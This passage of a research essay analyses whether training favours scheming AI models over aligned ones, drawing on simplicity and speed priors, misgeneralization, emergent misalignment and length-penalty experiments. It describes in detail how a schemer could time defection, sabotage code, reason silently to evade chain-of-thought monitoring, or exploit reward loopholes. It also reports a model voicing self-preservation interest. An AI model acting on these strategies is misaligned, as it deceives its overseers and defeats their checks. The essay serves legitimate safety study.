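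A commenter separated two effects that the post had combined. Adding data without changing the model's size should weaken the influence of the bias, while enlarging the model without adding data should strengthen it. Developers usually increase both, so the net effect isn't obvious. Another commenter pointed out that double descent disappears if developers stop training when performance on held-out data stops improving.

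A third objection is that smoothness and simplicity are different properties. Weight decay can make a function smoother without shortening its description, and a tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. Larger models might generalize better because they are smoother. Hubinger uses Occam's razor to infer from their better generalization that they are simpler, but this assumes the link between simplicity and generalization that the evidence was supposed to support. His post makes a more convincing case that *some* bias continues to matter than that the bias is toward simplicity.

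### What real runs look like

Hubinger's claim about larger models covers only those with zero training error. Language models don't reach zero loss in pretraining, because even an ideal predictor is often uncertain about the next word of a text. They also see much of their data only about once. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a first training phase that used about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of about 23 trillion. The developers had counted the best sources more than once in that pool.

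Repeating training data is becoming more common as good data run short, but these runs still make far fewer passes than unlimited training on a fixed dataset would. The models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) made four passes through 570 billion tokens of high-quality text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed repeated specialist text with web pages seen once, and found that mathematics was best repeated about five times. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) reports that a second pass is worth 87% to 102% as much as the same amount of new data. After four or five passes, repeated tokens are worth only about half as much as new ones on average, though runs with many more tokens per parameter can tolerate about ten passes.

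Over 20 trillion tokens, a rule would lose a 20-bit head start if its predictions were worse by just a trillionth of a bit per token. But gradient descent couldn't detect such a small difference among the random variation between batches, and developers with a fixed computing budget stop training while the loss is still falling. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang et al., 2026) provides evidence that models miss much larger gains from their pretraining data. When Llama 3.1 8B could look up that data while answering questions, and had extra computation to work through what it found, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 10 percentage points.

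Reinforcement learning usually provides much less evidence than pretraining. If a model writes 10,000 words to solve a problem and learns only whether it passed, the result provides at most one bit of information on average, and only about 0.08 bits if the model already passes 99% of the time. Pretraining on the same amount of text would provide a correct answer for every word. So the habits and concepts a model brings from pretraining can strongly influence which goal it ends up with.

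Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked at the opposite situation, with only 200 million tokens but as much computation as they needed. Under the standard recipe, too many passes through the data made models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then tuned the weight decay for each size. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount, and with it the loss $\mathcal{L}$ fell steadily as the number of parameters $N$ (in billions) grew:

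$$\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43.$$

So the loss that models approach as they grow depends on the training recipe. The best loss under the standard recipe was 3.75, and the estimated limit with tuned weight decay was 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many large models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. When Kim and colleagues extrapolated the three recipes to unlimited data, the estimated losses were nearly the same, between 1.89 and 1.96. These are rough extrapolations from at most 1.6 billion tokens, but they fit the example of rules A and B, in which a bias matters less as data from the same source accumulate. They don't show that the three recipes would produce models that behave alike on data from a different source.

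The benefit of averaging also suggests single models miss patterns that others find. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that each network tends to learn only one of several useful features, and independently trained networks learn different ones. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, gave most of the benefit, so with limited data, two runs of the same recipe can differ in useful ways.

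### Collections of heuristics

A model that hasn't fitted its data perfectly may not follow any single rule. Suppose a general rule takes 400 bits and predicts every label, but is useless until it is complete. A learner could instead collect heuristics that take 40 bits each. With no heuristics it loses 1 bit per example, and each new one halves the loss. After $k$ heuristics and $N$ examples, the total is

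$$40k + \frac{N}{2^k}.$$

With 1,000 examples, the shortest total description uses four heuristics and takes about 223 bits. With 10,000, it uses seven and takes about 358 bits. The general rule gives a shorter description only when there are more than 20,480 examples, so with fewer, even a learner that minimizes description length exactly will choose the heuristics. Gradient descent might keep them beyond that point, because each heuristic reduces the loss as soon as the network learns it, while a partly learned general rule doesn't.

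In Hubinger's comparison, training could favour a collection of habits with no overall goal over both the schemer and the model with the intended goal. A comparison limited to models that fit the training data perfectly would exclude this collection, because it always makes some errors. Such a model might be safer than a schemer, because its habits don't serve a hidden plan, but its behaviour in new situations could be harder to predict.

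*How likely is deceptive alignment?* partly allows for this, since Hubinger expects real models to be mixtures and thinks the same analysis can predict how much of each kind they contain. That could work if continued training gradually replaces the heuristics with one of the perfect solutions. If training stops first, the mixture depends on which heuristics were easiest to learn and how much each one reduced the loss. Comparing the lengths of three finished goals doesn't measure either.

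## Whether training favours fast computation

Hubinger compares his three kinds of model by speed as well as by length, and the schemer is at a disadvantage on speed. A model that shares its developers' goals can start on the task immediately, while a schemer first has to work out, for each input, why it should cooperate and what that involves. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger sees some hope in this, but not a great deal.

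### What scheming costs

Carlsmith thinks a capable model would probably find it easy to decide to cooperate, but it would have to keep checking whether it could safely stop cooperating, which is harder if developers monitor it closely and set traps. He compares this to choosing the right day for a coup in a country where the police constantly try to trick people into attempting one. A schemer that waits too long gives its developers time to make their systems safe, and one that spends too much effort checking does worse at its task. Some schemers might also sabotage their developers' work in the meantime, for example by hiding flaws in code, and concealing this would take more effort.

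Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a schemer uses to decide to cooperate. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can carry out at most 10,000 sequential steps per input. If the decision takes ten steps and the network can't start on the task until it has finished them, the schemer loses 0.1% of its computation. By his earlier estimate, representing a concept like honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters, so a simpler goal can't save more than that. He concludes that a schemer probably loses more from the extra reasoning than it gains from having a simpler goal.

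The two percentages are shares of different resources, so the comparison depends on how much each resource is worth. Under the speed prior that Filan and colleagues study, which charges for the logarithm of running time, taking 0.1% longer costs only

$$\log_2 1.001 \approx 0.0014 \text{ bits}.$$

A schemer whose goal is 7 bits shorter would have to run 128 times as long to lose that advantage. Carlsmith's conclusion therefore requires a much heavier penalty on running time than this prior imposes.

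Memory could further reduce the extra computation that scheming requires. Hubinger points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a schemer that can store what its developers want only has to look it up the next time. Carlsmith replies that a stored conclusion takes up space, much as a longer goal would. Training might also keep the conclusion "do well in training" and discard the goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

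### Would a faster model be a worse one?

Hubinger's main worry is that a strong penalty on computation would make models uncompetitive. He cites double descent, in which test error peaks at the interpolation threshold. Developers would land on that threshold if they chose the smallest model that fits all its training data. He infers that real-world data follow a simplicity prior rather than a speed prior. He also points to physics, where the equations of the standard model fit on a page but are extremely slow to simulate.

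The evidence from double descent is weaker than it looks, because a small model isn't necessarily a fast one. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objected that these experiments vary a network's width, while networks of the same depth take about the same time to run. Hubinger himself notes that networks with very different width-to-depth ratios can perform equally well, so developers could penalize depth without losing much performance. Carlsmith cites AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's objection that current models don't fit their training data, so the threshold may not be very relevant to them. Human brains also handle complex tasks well with a lot of memory but very slow sequential steps.

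The 2022 post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a moderate penalty would be enough. It compares three programs:

| Program | Length | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: stores a good substitute for the intended goal | Medium | Shortest |
| Slow schemer: stores the simplest goal and works out the rest each time | Shortest | Longest |
| Fast schemer: stores the substitute, its own goal and a test for whether training is over | Longest | Slightly longer than honest |

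The fast schemer does worse than the honest program on both measures. The slow schemer does better than the honest program only if working out what the developers want takes fewer resources than storing it. The post suggests, as an intuition, that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources, because working it out means searching through several candidates. It describes this intuition as vague and proposes measuring the resources used in existing models.

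A model might also search for an algorithm while it runs, as in Hubinger's argument about minimal circuits. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists this as a rebuttal to the hope that a sharp speed prior would "squeeze out" deceptive thinking. A fast search tends to find algorithms that are easy to specify, so penalising computation time could bring back a preference for short descriptions inside the model.

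### A limit without a price

These arguments assume that training rewards speed, but, as Belrose objected, developers fix an ordinary network's running time in advance. A forward pass takes an input once through every layer, so a 100-layer network that has computed its answer by layer 20 still runs the other 80. Finishing early doesn't lower the loss, so gradient descent doesn't favour it. Hubinger accepts that a network's size has traditionally made speed "more of a hard cap than a soft bias".

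A schemer may also predict slightly less well, because the layers and units it uses to reason about its own goal can't also be used for the task. This disadvantage comes from fitting the training data less well, so it doesn't require training to prefer faster models among those that fit equally well. It matters only if the task needs that capacity. If the schemer's reasoning runs in parallel with useful work, it might not delay the task. Carlsmith thinks other influences, such as how early developers stop training, could easily outweigh a difference of 0.1%.

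Looped networks lift the limit on depth by applying the same layers repeatedly. But if developers fix the number of loops, the network gains nothing by finishing early. The developers themselves have a reason to favour speed, because doubling the number of loops halves the number of training episodes they can run on a fixed budget. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes starting with few loops and adding more only until the model performs well. An honest program might then have just enough time, while a slow schemer, which has to finish its own reasoning before doing the same work, would not. The method could fail if the model keeps a memory between episodes, because it could then spread its reasoning over all of them.

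### Paying for each token

A language model that writes out its reasoning runs another forward pass for every token and can use what it has already written. *C3oT* (2024) cites Merrill and Sabharwal's finding that the computational power this adds depends crucially on the number of intermediate steps. The amount of computation can differ between answers, so training could favour answers that use less.

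Hubinger suggested that written reasoning might bias a model towards low average computation, so that it uses the shortest reasoning that works for each input. He expected this to discourage scheming on easy inputs, where scheming would serve no purpose, but thought it might still be the easiest approach on inputs that need long reasoning anyway.

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably create a bias towards fast computation by itself. It tends to make reasoning longer, as Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) note in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. But some pressures favour shorter reasoning. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several answers to the same mathematics question and found that the shortest was right more often than a random one, by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on average. In *Why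 Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), larger and stronger models converged on shorter reasoning. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), some reward designs made reasoning collapse to about ten tokens, apparently because shorter reasoning received higher rewards at the start of training.

Developers can also penalise length directly. In the simplest scheme, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and a correct one gets 1 minus a small amount per token. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger penalty per token on easier questions, meaning those the model usually solves. This halved one model's token use without a significant drop in performance.

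A moderate penalty on the length of written reasoning can even improve a model's accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained the same models with penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On one set of competition problems, a model reached 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens per answer. With no penalty, it used over 12,000 tokens and reached 19.5%. Very strong penalties lowered accuracy. Hubinger's worry about competitiveness therefore seems right for extreme penalties on written reasoning, but not for mild ones.

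### When 50 tokens matter

Under the scheme of Xiang and colleagues, an answer $y$ to question $x$ earns

$$R = \text{correct} - \beta \times \text{length}(y) \times \max\left(\text{acc}(x), \tfrac{1}{G}\right),$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0, $\text{acc}(x)$ is the share of attempts that succeed, and $G$ is the number of attempts at each question. Suppose a schemer writes 50 extra tokens per answer to work out why it should cooperate. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and 16 attempts, a setting that Nohara and colleagues used, the tokens cost the following:

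| Attempts that succeed | Cost of 50 tokens | Rise in success rate needed to pay for them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.005 | Impossible, since the rate is already 100% |
| Half | 0.0025 | 0.25 percentage points |
| One in 16, or fewer | 0.0003 | 0.03 percentage points |

If the schemer and a model with the intended goal solve the same number of problems, the schemer receives less reward in every row. On a hard question, though, a tiny increase in the schemer's success rate would make up the difference.

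Training also has to detect this 0.0025 difference in reward amid random variation. Suppose answers average 5,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,250, or 45% of the average, the spread Nohara and colleagues measured for one model early in training. On questions the model solves half the time, luck changes the reward by far more than 0.0025, and it would take roughly 80,000 answers of each kind just for the average difference to be as large as its standard error. On questions the model always solves, only length varies, and about 4,000 of each would be enough. One of Nohara and colleagues' longer runs produced about 490,000 answers in total. A penalty like this could therefore plausibly discourage written scheming on easy questions, but its effect on harder ones would be weak.

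The penalty applies only to tokens. A schemer that did its ten steps of reasoning inside a forward pass would avoid the penalty, so training could favour schemers that reason silently over those that write their reasoning down. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes some newer systems that replace written reasoning with a small number of continuous internal states. Counting written tokens would miss that computation too.

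### What models leave out

Experiments with small models suggest that length penalties change which strategies a model uses as well as how many words it writes. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics and penalised long correct answers. They then asked it to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained only one. The original model checked every word and was right 94% of the time, compared with 84% for the trained model. In half of its failures, the trained model checked whole paragraphs from the start instead of individual words. Prompting it to work step by step made it check every word again.

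The same researchers asked models to move one function in a piece of code and return the whole file. The most heavily penalized model moved the function but often stopped copying out the rest of the file. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, the model's performance recovered completely. Another model that read its reasoning couldn't detect the decision to skip the tedious copying.

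Shortening a model's reasoning cuts some parts more than others. *ConPress* (2026) used a different method, based on prompts containing several questions, and found that exploration and checking became much rarer while planning hardly changed. If scheming follows the same pattern, shortening would cut a model's checks for a chance to stop cooperating more than its plan to cooperate. A compressed model in *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) stopped writing out calculations and kept only the high-level steps, so a model that writes fewer steps has not necessarily abandoned a plan.

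Penalising long reasoning can also favour cheating. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a way to detect models that exploit a flaw in the reward: cut a model's reasoning short and measure how much reward it still earns. A cheating model needs only a small fraction of its reasoning to score well. If a loophole takes 100 tokens and an honest solution takes 2,000, a length penalty adds to the loophole's advantage. The speed argument therefore favours the intended goal over scheming, but ranks a short exploit above both.

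It is less clear whether length penalties make models hide the reasons for their answers. Feron and a co-author gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Models trained with stronger penalties more often admitted in their reasoning that they had relied on the hint. Arora and Zanette had earlier reported the opposite, but they counted any mention of the hint, even if the model then dismissed it. The admission rates also varied a lot with the hint's position in the prompt.

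The speed argument also assumes that deception takes more thought than honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work. The models generally recommended honesty more often the longer they reasoned, starting from about 80% of the time when they answered at once. Rewording the question or sampling a new answer reversed deceptive choices much more often than honest ones. However, recommending that someone else lie is very different from scheming, and the researchers varied the prompt, not the training.

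Longer reasoning doesn't always help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that it led some models to rely on irrelevant features they had ignored at first, and that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. Penalising long reasoning could therefore remove worrying reasoning in one model and the reasoning that leads to honest answers in another.

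## What trained models show about misgeneralization

A model misgeneralizes when it behaves competently in new situations but follows a rule or goal other than the intended one, though both fitted the training data. The simplicity idealization predicts that training will pick the unintended rule if both rules fit and the unintended one has a shorter description. Researchers can test this by designing the training data so that they know both rules in advance. They also need an estimate of each rule's description length that doesn't depend on the result, or the prediction could never fail.

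### The coin at the end of the level

Hubinger's example of an agent that ran to the right because the coin was always there describes a real experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agents still reached the end competently but generally ignored the coin.

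Agents like this still pick up many coins by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

Slightly varying the coin's position during training greatly reduced misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level were enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

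This fits a bias towards short rules in one respect. The agent could have kept running right and learned an exception for each unusual level, but "go to the coin" is shorter than a rule with hundreds of exceptions. But the result only loosely limits how strongly training had favoured running right. An agent that trains on 100,000 levels would meet about 2,000 with a moved coin. If each provided one bit of evidence against running right, they would together outweigh any initial bias towards it of less than 2,000 bits.

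Running right is probably the shorter rule, since it doesn't require recognizing a coin, but nobody measured its length. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may also learn a substitute for the intended goal because it comes up more often in training than the reward does. In one of their games, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest, even though half were useless. "Collect keys" isn't obviously shorter than "open chests", so frequency seems the better explanation here.

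The same training can also produce more than one substitute for the intended goal. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it reached the wall. Anyone predicting "the shortest rule that fits" would have to make a separate prediction for each part of the system.

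### Shortcuts in images

Image classifiers provide a better test, because researchers have estimated each feature's complexity separately from how much networks rely on it. Scimeca and colleagues, for example, ranked colour, size, shape and orientation. A preference for colour also appears in reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

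Most real shortcuts don't fit the training data perfectly. Marty and colleagues mention a standard test in which a classifier sorts photographs into water birds and land birds. Water in the background usually indicates a water bird, but some water birds are on land. Suppose the background gives the right answer in 95% of 5,000 photographs. Correcting the errors of a classifier that relies on the background takes about 0.29 bits per photograph, or 1,430 bits in total. A classifier that recognizes the birds themselves could easily take more than 1,430 extra bits to describe, in which case the shortest total description uses the background.

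Storing a list of the 250 exceptions would also take about 1,430 bits. So even a classifier with a perfect training score may be relying on the background and memorized exceptions instead of recognizing birds.

### Bad advice that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". It mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security course.

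Two rules fit training data that shows bad behavior on only one kind of task. The narrow rule is to behave badly on that kind of task, and the general rule is to behave badly everywhere. The general rule is shorter in English because it has no condition. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) compares the two rules inside a network, using bad medical advice instead of code.

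They first had to produce a model that followed the narrow rule. Mixing in good advice from other fields didn't work, because the model either became broadly misaligned or hardly learned to give bad medical advice. They succeeded by penalizing the model when its output probabilities in other fields moved away from the original model's.

| Training data | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
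|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice from other fields | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty on changes in other fields | Up to 65% | 0% |

They made three pairs of narrow and general solutions. One pair used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the network's activations. The other two used LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed.

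Next, they scaled each solution up and down to find the size, or norm, at which it fitted the medical data best. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm than the general ones, and even at its best size, each narrow solution had a higher loss. To test stability, they replaced the trained weights $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y,$$

where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$. At every noise level $\varepsilon$, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. And when they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models became broadly misaligned again.

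This is one of the most direct measurements of inductive bias in a language model. Training moved toward the general solution even when it started from the narrow one, so the difficulty of finding the narrow solution can't be the whole explanation. Small norm and stability under noise are rough measures of simplicity, because a solution with both takes fewer bits to specify.

But the general solution also fitted the training data better, so the two rules didn't score equally. One commenter on the post suggested this could be because a model following the narrow rule has to decide whether each question is medical. A question about jaw pain, for example, might be medical or dental. If the model is only 95% sure and lowers the probability of a bad answer to match, it loses about 0.07 bits per example, or 444 bits over 6,000 examples. The general rule avoids this loss because it gives bad answers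 to everything. Another commenter pointed out that an extra penalty usually makes a model fit its training data less well, so the best possible narrow solution might do better than the ones in the experiment.

Which solution counts as simpler also depends on how simplicity is measured. The general solution needed smaller weights, but it changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as the narrow one did, even on medical questions. If "simple" meant the smallest change in behaviour from the original model, the narrow solution would be simpler.

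### Later tests and disputes

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a less harmful solution that ordinary training might find. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules. No run was meaningfully less misaligned than another that had fitted the data equally well. This supports the view that training strongly favours the general solution, though they varied the schedule for only one model and one data set.

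It is less clear that small norm is the reason. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one field and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the two rates, the results lay close to a line

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

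where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. The slope $\beta$ measures how readily the behaviour spreads. If norm were the main reason for the spread, stronger weight decay should make the slope steeper. But the slopes for one model differed by at most 0.13 across all the weight-decay settings, and limiting the adapters to fewer dimensions had just as little effect. (Gradient descent may favour small changes to the weights even without weight decay, so this doesn't rule norm out.)

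The choice of layers mattered more. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on bad medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If the rate of unsafe medical advice rose from 50% to 84% (one standard deviation), a do-it-yourself rate that started at 16% would rise to about 36% with the first slope but only 26% with the second. The data and the two candidate rules were the same in both cases, so the rules' relative lengths in English can't explain the difference. For sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behaviour spread almost completely.

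Some of the basic measurements are also in dispute. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment and at first found that about 40 examples of good advice reversed it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the quick recovery largely disappeared once they matched the lengths. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a model's misalignment rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the rate doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

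Training data that isn't malicious can also produce misaligned answers. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, reports fine-tuning models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on a taste for toilet humour. About 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers to general questions were misaligned, similar to the 4.0% that other researchers had reported for insecure code. At these low rates, some of the effect may come from fine-tuning on unusual data of any kind. That would not as easily explain the 40% that Turner, Soligo and colleagues found.

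### When harmless examples teach a condition

When some of the training data is harmless, the rule "behave badly everywhere" no longer fits, and a conditional rule fits well enough to justify its extra length. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on normal recipes, except that the 20% involving fish contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

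The narrowest rule that fits these data is to poison fish recipes. The model learned a broader rule, to misbehave in many ways when the sea or fish came up. So the harmless data made the general bad behaviour conditional but did not remove it.

Training on insecure code had a similar effect. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation seemed almost perfectly aligned on standard questions. When it was asked to format its answers as Python strings, 22.3% of them were misaligned.

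This is roughly what we would expect from a two-part code, which counts the bits needed to describe both the rule and its errors, and it is a reason for caution in generalizing from the CoinRun result. Moving the coin in a few levels led agents to learn the intended goal, because going to the coin worked in every level. The ordinary conversations did not lead GPT-4o to the intended behaviour, because the training data still contained the insecure code, which didn't fit that behaviour.

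### The pretrained model as the prior

A CoinRun agent starts from random weights, but fine-tuning starts from a network that already contains a huge number of concepts. The relevant length of a rule $r$ in fine-tuning is therefore something like $K(r \mid w_0)$, where $w_0$ is the pretrained weights, rather than $K(r)$. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring length this way, relative to the information already available.

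Measuring description length from a pretrained model instead of from scratch can reverse which of two rules is shorter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing from scratch how to give bad medical advice takes 20,000 bits, and describing a character who does harm in every field takes 100,000. The narrow rule is then much shorter. But a model trained on a large part of the internet already contains many such characters. If there are about 1,000 to choose from, selecting a malicious one takes about 10 bits. Adding "only on medical questions" might take 10 more, which would make the narrow rule longer than the general one.

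There is evidence that fine-tuning does reuse something of this kind. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same text twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the difference in the network's activity between the two prompts was similar across four unrelated fields. Blocking activity along the directions of this difference during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding activity along the same directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

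Blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so this experiment doesn't show that the narrow rule is learnable but harder to learn. Nadaf also tested whether the loss was unusually flat along the corresponding directions in the weights, which would have made them simple in the sense of singular learning theory. Instead, the loss rose with the square of the distance, as it did in random directions, but about seven times as steeply overall. Being easy to reach from the pretrained model and having a low learning coefficient may therefore be quite different properties.

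Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, changed the starting point directly by fine-tuning 120 models to do things like mention goblins or flatter users, each under a particular system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). A behaviour stayed more closely tied to its prompt the further that prompt moved the network's activity from where it was with no system prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

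A follow-up experiment first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful" prompt as it would with no prompt, then taught it sycophancy under the playful prompt. Sycophancy was then 5.6 percentage points more common under the playful prompt than under others, compared with 26 points without the first step. The sycophancy data were identical in both cases, so the difference came from what the model had learned beforehand. The effect on goblins was much smaller, with the gap falling from 61.9 points to 51.3.

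### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) turn this idea into a general account of AI assistants. They propose that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that. If the user asked for insecure code for a security course, writing it is just helpful, which the Assistant already was, so training on it doesn't cause this change.

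In Bayesian terms, pretraining supplies a prior over characters, and each fine-tuning example is evidence about which character is speaking. Marks and colleagues think it is probably too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates on this evidence.

A model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of such answers. In GPT-4o, researchers found a feature of the network's activity that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

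Marks and colleagues also argue that training has an inductive bias towards reusing personas, because adapting an existing mechanism is easier than building a new one. They compare this to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. The argument seems plausible, but the comparison is an analogy rather than a measurement. They point out that networks can learn to pursue goals from scratch, as game-playing systems do, and expect that much longer reinforcement learning could produce goals that don't belong to any persona.

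The account has the same weakness as description length: it is easy to name a suitable character after seeing the result. It makes a prediction only if someone names the character first. For example, it could predict that training on insecure code should cause more misalignment than training on the same code written for a course. In Nadaf's model, the first step of training did push slightly harder towards misaligned answers with the insecure version. But after 375 steps, the model trained on that version gave misaligned answers between 1.8% and 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version, so the final behaviour didn't fit the prediction.

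If the account is roughly right, the comparison between a schemer and a model with the intended goal would depend on which character is easiest to select from the pretrained model and is supported by the training data, rather than on which goal has the shorter description. Pretraining text contains many helpful professionals and many stories about AI systems that deceive their makers. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data made the final assistant better behaved, and adding descriptions of harmful AI made it worse. Developers may therefore be able to change this prior, which they couldn't do with the Solomonoff prior.

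### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Developers could also accidentally create a choice between two rules. Suppose they want to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, but they penalize it only when its written reasoning openly discusses one.

A model could avoid this penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. For a model that already takes shortcuts, leaving out a few sentences is probably a smaller change than learning to find honest solutions, so a bias towards small changes from the starting point would favour silence. But if a shortcut still earns reward, a model that takes it silently also scores better than one that gives it up. Training could therefore favour silence without any bias towards short descriptions.
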